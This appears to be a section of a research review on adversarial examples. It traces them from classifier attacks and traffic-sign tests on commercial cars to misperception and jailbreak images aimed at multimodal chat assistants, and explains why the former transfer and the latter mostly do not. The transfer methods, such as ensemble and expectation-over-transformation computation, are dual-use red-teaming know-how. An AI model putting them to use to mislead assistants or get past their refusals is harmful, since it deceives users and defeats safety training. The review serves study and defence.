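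Three years later, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reported that adversarial images transferred to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose models and training data the researchers did not know. Most of the untargeted images misled the service. Targeted images worked less often, with Clarifai.com returning a label close to the intended one for 18% of those computed on several public models together and 2% of those computed on a single model.

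These attacks used digital files. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed perturbed pictures, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. They computed the pattern for many simulated views at once:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big]$$

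Here $x'$ is the altered object, $y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $t$ is a random change in viewpoint, distance or lighting. The program maximises the average over such changes while keeping the object close to its original appearance. M-Attack applies the same idea with random crops, and the audio attacks apply it with simulated echoes.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained classified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

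Lu and colleagues objected in July 2017 that such signs were no threat to self-driving cars, because a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and a perturbation that works in one frame may fail in the next. When they photographed perturbed stop signs from various positions, a standard object detector recognised the signs in most of the pictures. But their perturbations were not designed to survive a change of view. Athalye and colleagues replied the same month with a printed, perturbed photograph of a kitten that a classifier classified as a computer at many sizes and angles.

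Lu and colleagues' next objection was that a classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's detector has to find the sign in a whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues responded in 2018 with stickers that hid stop signs from a detector. These exchanges showed that a moving camera is not a complete defence against an attacker who has the detector's weights. They left open whether the attacks would work on a commercial car, whose detector weights the attacker doesn't have.

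### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. Each attack puts a printed pattern on a real sign to stop the car recognising it. The researchers computed the patterns using two public detectors, then drove the cars on the roof of a parking structure towards stop signs and 25 mph signs. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when its driver would have needed it.

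None of the attacks had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original authors. The table compares their versions with the originals. RP2 is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and SIB and FTE are later attacks by other groups:

| Attack | Success on the attacked model, original | Success on the attacked model, rebuilt | Transfer rate in the original paper | Commercial tests that worked |
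|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The rebuilt attacks worked in only two of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, or 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, each in all three runs. Poor copies probably don't explain the failures on cars, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better on the models they were computed on. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate and failed on every car, although its own paper reported a success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

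Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so three failures for a single combination prove little. But 28 combinations failed all three runs, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

#### Cars that remember signs

The two percentages also measure different things. The older papers mostly counted the video frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. They placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. The car still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides the sign in most frames can therefore fail completely, because one second of clear view is enough for the car to register the sign.

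Their estimate of the chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach is

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The car can detect the sign from a distance $d$, which the researchers divide into $n$ stretches. In stretch $i$, the attack hides the sign in a share $f_i$ of the frames. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, so $d/(vt)$ is the number of chances it has to do so. Applied to a stop sign, the formula turns respectable frame counts into low success rates, in per cent:

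| Attack | Attacked model: frames | Attacked model: whole approach | Other models: frames | Other models: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it still recognised the stop sign in every test, and the car that two attacks fooled does have memory. The commercial detectors must have differed from the public ones in some other way too.

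Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, which may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed, but just over two seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole distance about 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, including one they did not test and listed only to obscure which four they did, and because it assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

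Memory helps an attacker who wants a car to show a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. Under a matching formula, SIB's fake stop signs would succeed 64.2% of the time on models they were not computed on, compared with 12.4% for its hidden signs. The researchers did not test fake signs on the real cars. They also left out attacks that turn one sign into another, so their results don't settle the claim in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system on the road.

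Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system, and the memory effect illustrates this broader problem.

### The case against small perturbations

Some researchers doubted that the field was studying a real danger. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers that assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. They searched for a real product where an attacker would have to accept such a limit, and could not find a compelling one.

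Their best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could spend days computing a subtle pattern that may not transfer, or could knock the sign over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in storms, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

The attackers that Gilmer and colleagues found make large, obvious changes. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers willingly accept the result. Spammers create images from scratch. Even when an attacker wants to be subtle, the perturbation budget is a poor measure of what people notice. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but changes many pixel values greatly.

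In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used evidence about actual attackers to argue that they mostly use simple tactics. When Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) presented the work, they reported finding no incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about, of which there were about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and when they looked closely at a few of the others, they found tricks known for decades.

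That sample of uncertain cases would miss a well-computed attack, because the attack would make the detector confident that a phishing page was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A company also has to decide whether protection is worth the price, because models trained to resist perturbations are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the two kinds of model. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary error. If every attack succeeds on the ordinary model and the hardened model treats attacks like any other input, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

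$$z = \frac{c\,p\,A}{1 - p + c\,p}$$

If the original model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the acceptable loss of accuracy, $z$, is 0.95 percentage points. The hardened model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one. But the result depends heavily on $p$ and $c$. Even if only one input in 10,000 were an attack, $z$ would be almost the same if each attack cost 100 times as much as an ordinary error.

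### Whether chat assistants change the argument

Zhang and colleagues accept much of this criticism of the older work. They reply that people could check a classifier's label at a glance but now trust an assistant's answers about pictures. Subtlety seemed pointless in an attack on a road sign, but they argue that it now allows an attack to do harm, because a picture that looks normal gives the user no warning.

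This answers the stop-sign example well. A seller who replaced a cheap watch's photograph with one of a Rolex would mislead shoppers as well as the assistant and leave obvious evidence of fraud, whereas a perturbed photograph looks like an honest listing.

The reply only partly meets the challenge that Gilmer and colleagues set, because even here the perturbation doesn't need to be undetectable. The shopper has no original to compare with the picture, and the seller can choose which photograph to start from. Under Gilmer and colleagues' classification, the seller needs an input that doesn't arouse suspicion, which is a much looser requirement than keeping the perturbation small. Tests at 4/255 or 8/255 may therefore underestimate what a seller could do without arousing suspicion. The reply also doesn't show that anyone has chosen this method over easier kinds of fraud.

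### Five points of comparison

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out systematically and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. Two of the four researchers, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the ETH Zurich tests of perturbed pictures. The paper's argument applies better to some multimodal attacks than to others.

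#### Shared benchmarks and standard attacks

Classifier researchers settled on a common measure, the share of test pictures that a model $f$ gets wrong after an attack within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

In classic computer vision, each picture has a known label, so nobody has to judge whether the model's answer is correct. Jailbreaks have no such label, and Rando and colleagues point out that using another language model as the judge can become circular. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses. Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on the input, because a model should refuse to give certain information however someone asks for it.

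Misperception attacks are partly comparable with classic computer vision attacks. They still use a perturbation budget and the standard search methods, and several teams use the same source images. But the model answers in free text, so the success rate depends on a similarity threshold.

Evaluations in the older field were less consistent than this comparison may suggest. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttackBench* that each new classifier attack appears to beat its predecessors because its inventors used different settings and allowed different amounts of computation. They present their benchmark as the first to compare such attacks fairly, more than ten years after the discovery of adversarial examples. Comparisons among multimodal attacks also use inconsistent settings and amounts of computation.

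#### Targets that stay fixed

Most classifier research used models that anyone could download and test again years later. Closed chat models change or disappear, and Rando and colleagues write that companies often don't announce the changes.

Classic research on commercial targets is also hard to replicate. Nobody can repeat the 2016 test on the version of Clarifai that existed then. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which, so other groups can't tell from the paper which one was vulnerable. But commercial targets were the exception in classifier research, whereas they provide much of the most important evidence on misperception attacks against chat systems.

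#### Independent reruns

Classifier researchers retested defences more rigorously than anything else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports breaking seven of nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Across this and two related papers, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that turned out weaker than first claimed. Results like these led researchers to publish advice on testing, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

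The people who retested those defences were trying to break them, which gave them a strong incentive to be thorough. Multimodal researchers lack that incentive because they mostly rerun old attacks as baselines for their own. Few multimodal attacks have been checked as well as M-Attack. Classic research could also be hard to rerun. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and code had been released for only half of them.

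Gilmer and colleagues also describe a check that needs no new experiment. An attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less, so the opposite result suggests an incomplete evaluation. In the table of sign attacks, RP2 and FTE both show this reversal, with lower estimates for the whole approach on the models they were computed on than on other models. The estimate for other models is an average over six, some of which may be easier to fool, so the reversal justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a mistake.

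#### Physical tests

Classic computer vision research is well ahead in physical-world testing. It progressed from printed images to solid objects to commercial cars, and the tests on cars greatly changed the findings. Multimodal research includes tests of sound played over the air and some tests of readable signs shown to robots, but the main tests of perturbed images on GPT, Gemini and Claude used digital files.

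For many uses, a real attacker would also send a file, as when a seller uploads a photograph without printing it. The equivalent of driving past a road sign is then to test the whole route from the seller's upload to the assistant's answer. Skipping that test is risky, because in the car studies, attacks that transferred well between research models mostly failed in finished products. The older physical tests are directly relevant to assistants that take input from a camera.

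#### Observed harm

There is no well-documented case in either field of a criminal using a computed perturbation to harm someone. This absence is more informative about classifiers, because companies had already used them for years when Apruzzese and colleagues searched the incident records. The search predates public access to multimodal chat assistants, so it provides no evidence about them. In both fields, the attacks known to work on real products without special access tend to be crude, such as filming a television screen or writing an instruction on a picture.

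### Why misperception images transfer and jailbreak images mostly don't

Perturbed images that make a model misidentify their content transfer to commercial chat systems, much as earlier ones transferred to Clarifai's image classifier. But images designed to jailbreak a model mostly fail to transfer, even between open models. These findings are consistent because the two attacks depend on different parts of the system.

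A misperception attack only has to mislead the encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the language model behaves. Encoders trained on captioned photographs all have to distinguish the same kinds of objects and scenes, so they probably learn many of the same features, as classifiers trained on similar labelled pictures did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to "low-level perceptual representations" that different models share. "Low-level" may be an understatement, because M-Attack works better when it builds recognisable shapes into the perturbation. This suggests that the encoders share fairly high-level representations of what things look like.

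The method has barely changed either. Computing the adversarial image on several models instead of one greatly improved targeted transfer, both in attacks on Clarifai and in M-Attack.

A jailbreak picture has to make the language model answer requests it would normally refuse. The usual method searches for any picture that has this effect on one open model, and the resulting vectors need not resemble those of any real photograph. Another model has a different connector and different safety training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to respond to those vectors in the same way. Attacks on classifiers did not face this obstacle because classifiers have no refusals to overcome.

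Schaeffer and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their jailbreak pictures failed to transfer even between models that shared an encoder. If training had left that encoder unchanged, both language models received the same vectors for each picture, so the attack must have failed at a later stage. The explanation also fits the partial successes of UltraBreak and of Ding and colleagues, because their pictures contain letter-like shapes or faint text that many models have learned to recognise.

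The contrast with classifiers is also smaller than the high transfer rates in the older work suggest, because those rates were mostly for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counted. A jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer, so the 18% transfer rate for targeted pictures is a fairer comparison. A direct test would generate misperception and jailbreak pictures on the same open models, with the same budget, and try both on the same targets. Recording the encoder's vectors as well as the answers would show at which stage each attack stops working.
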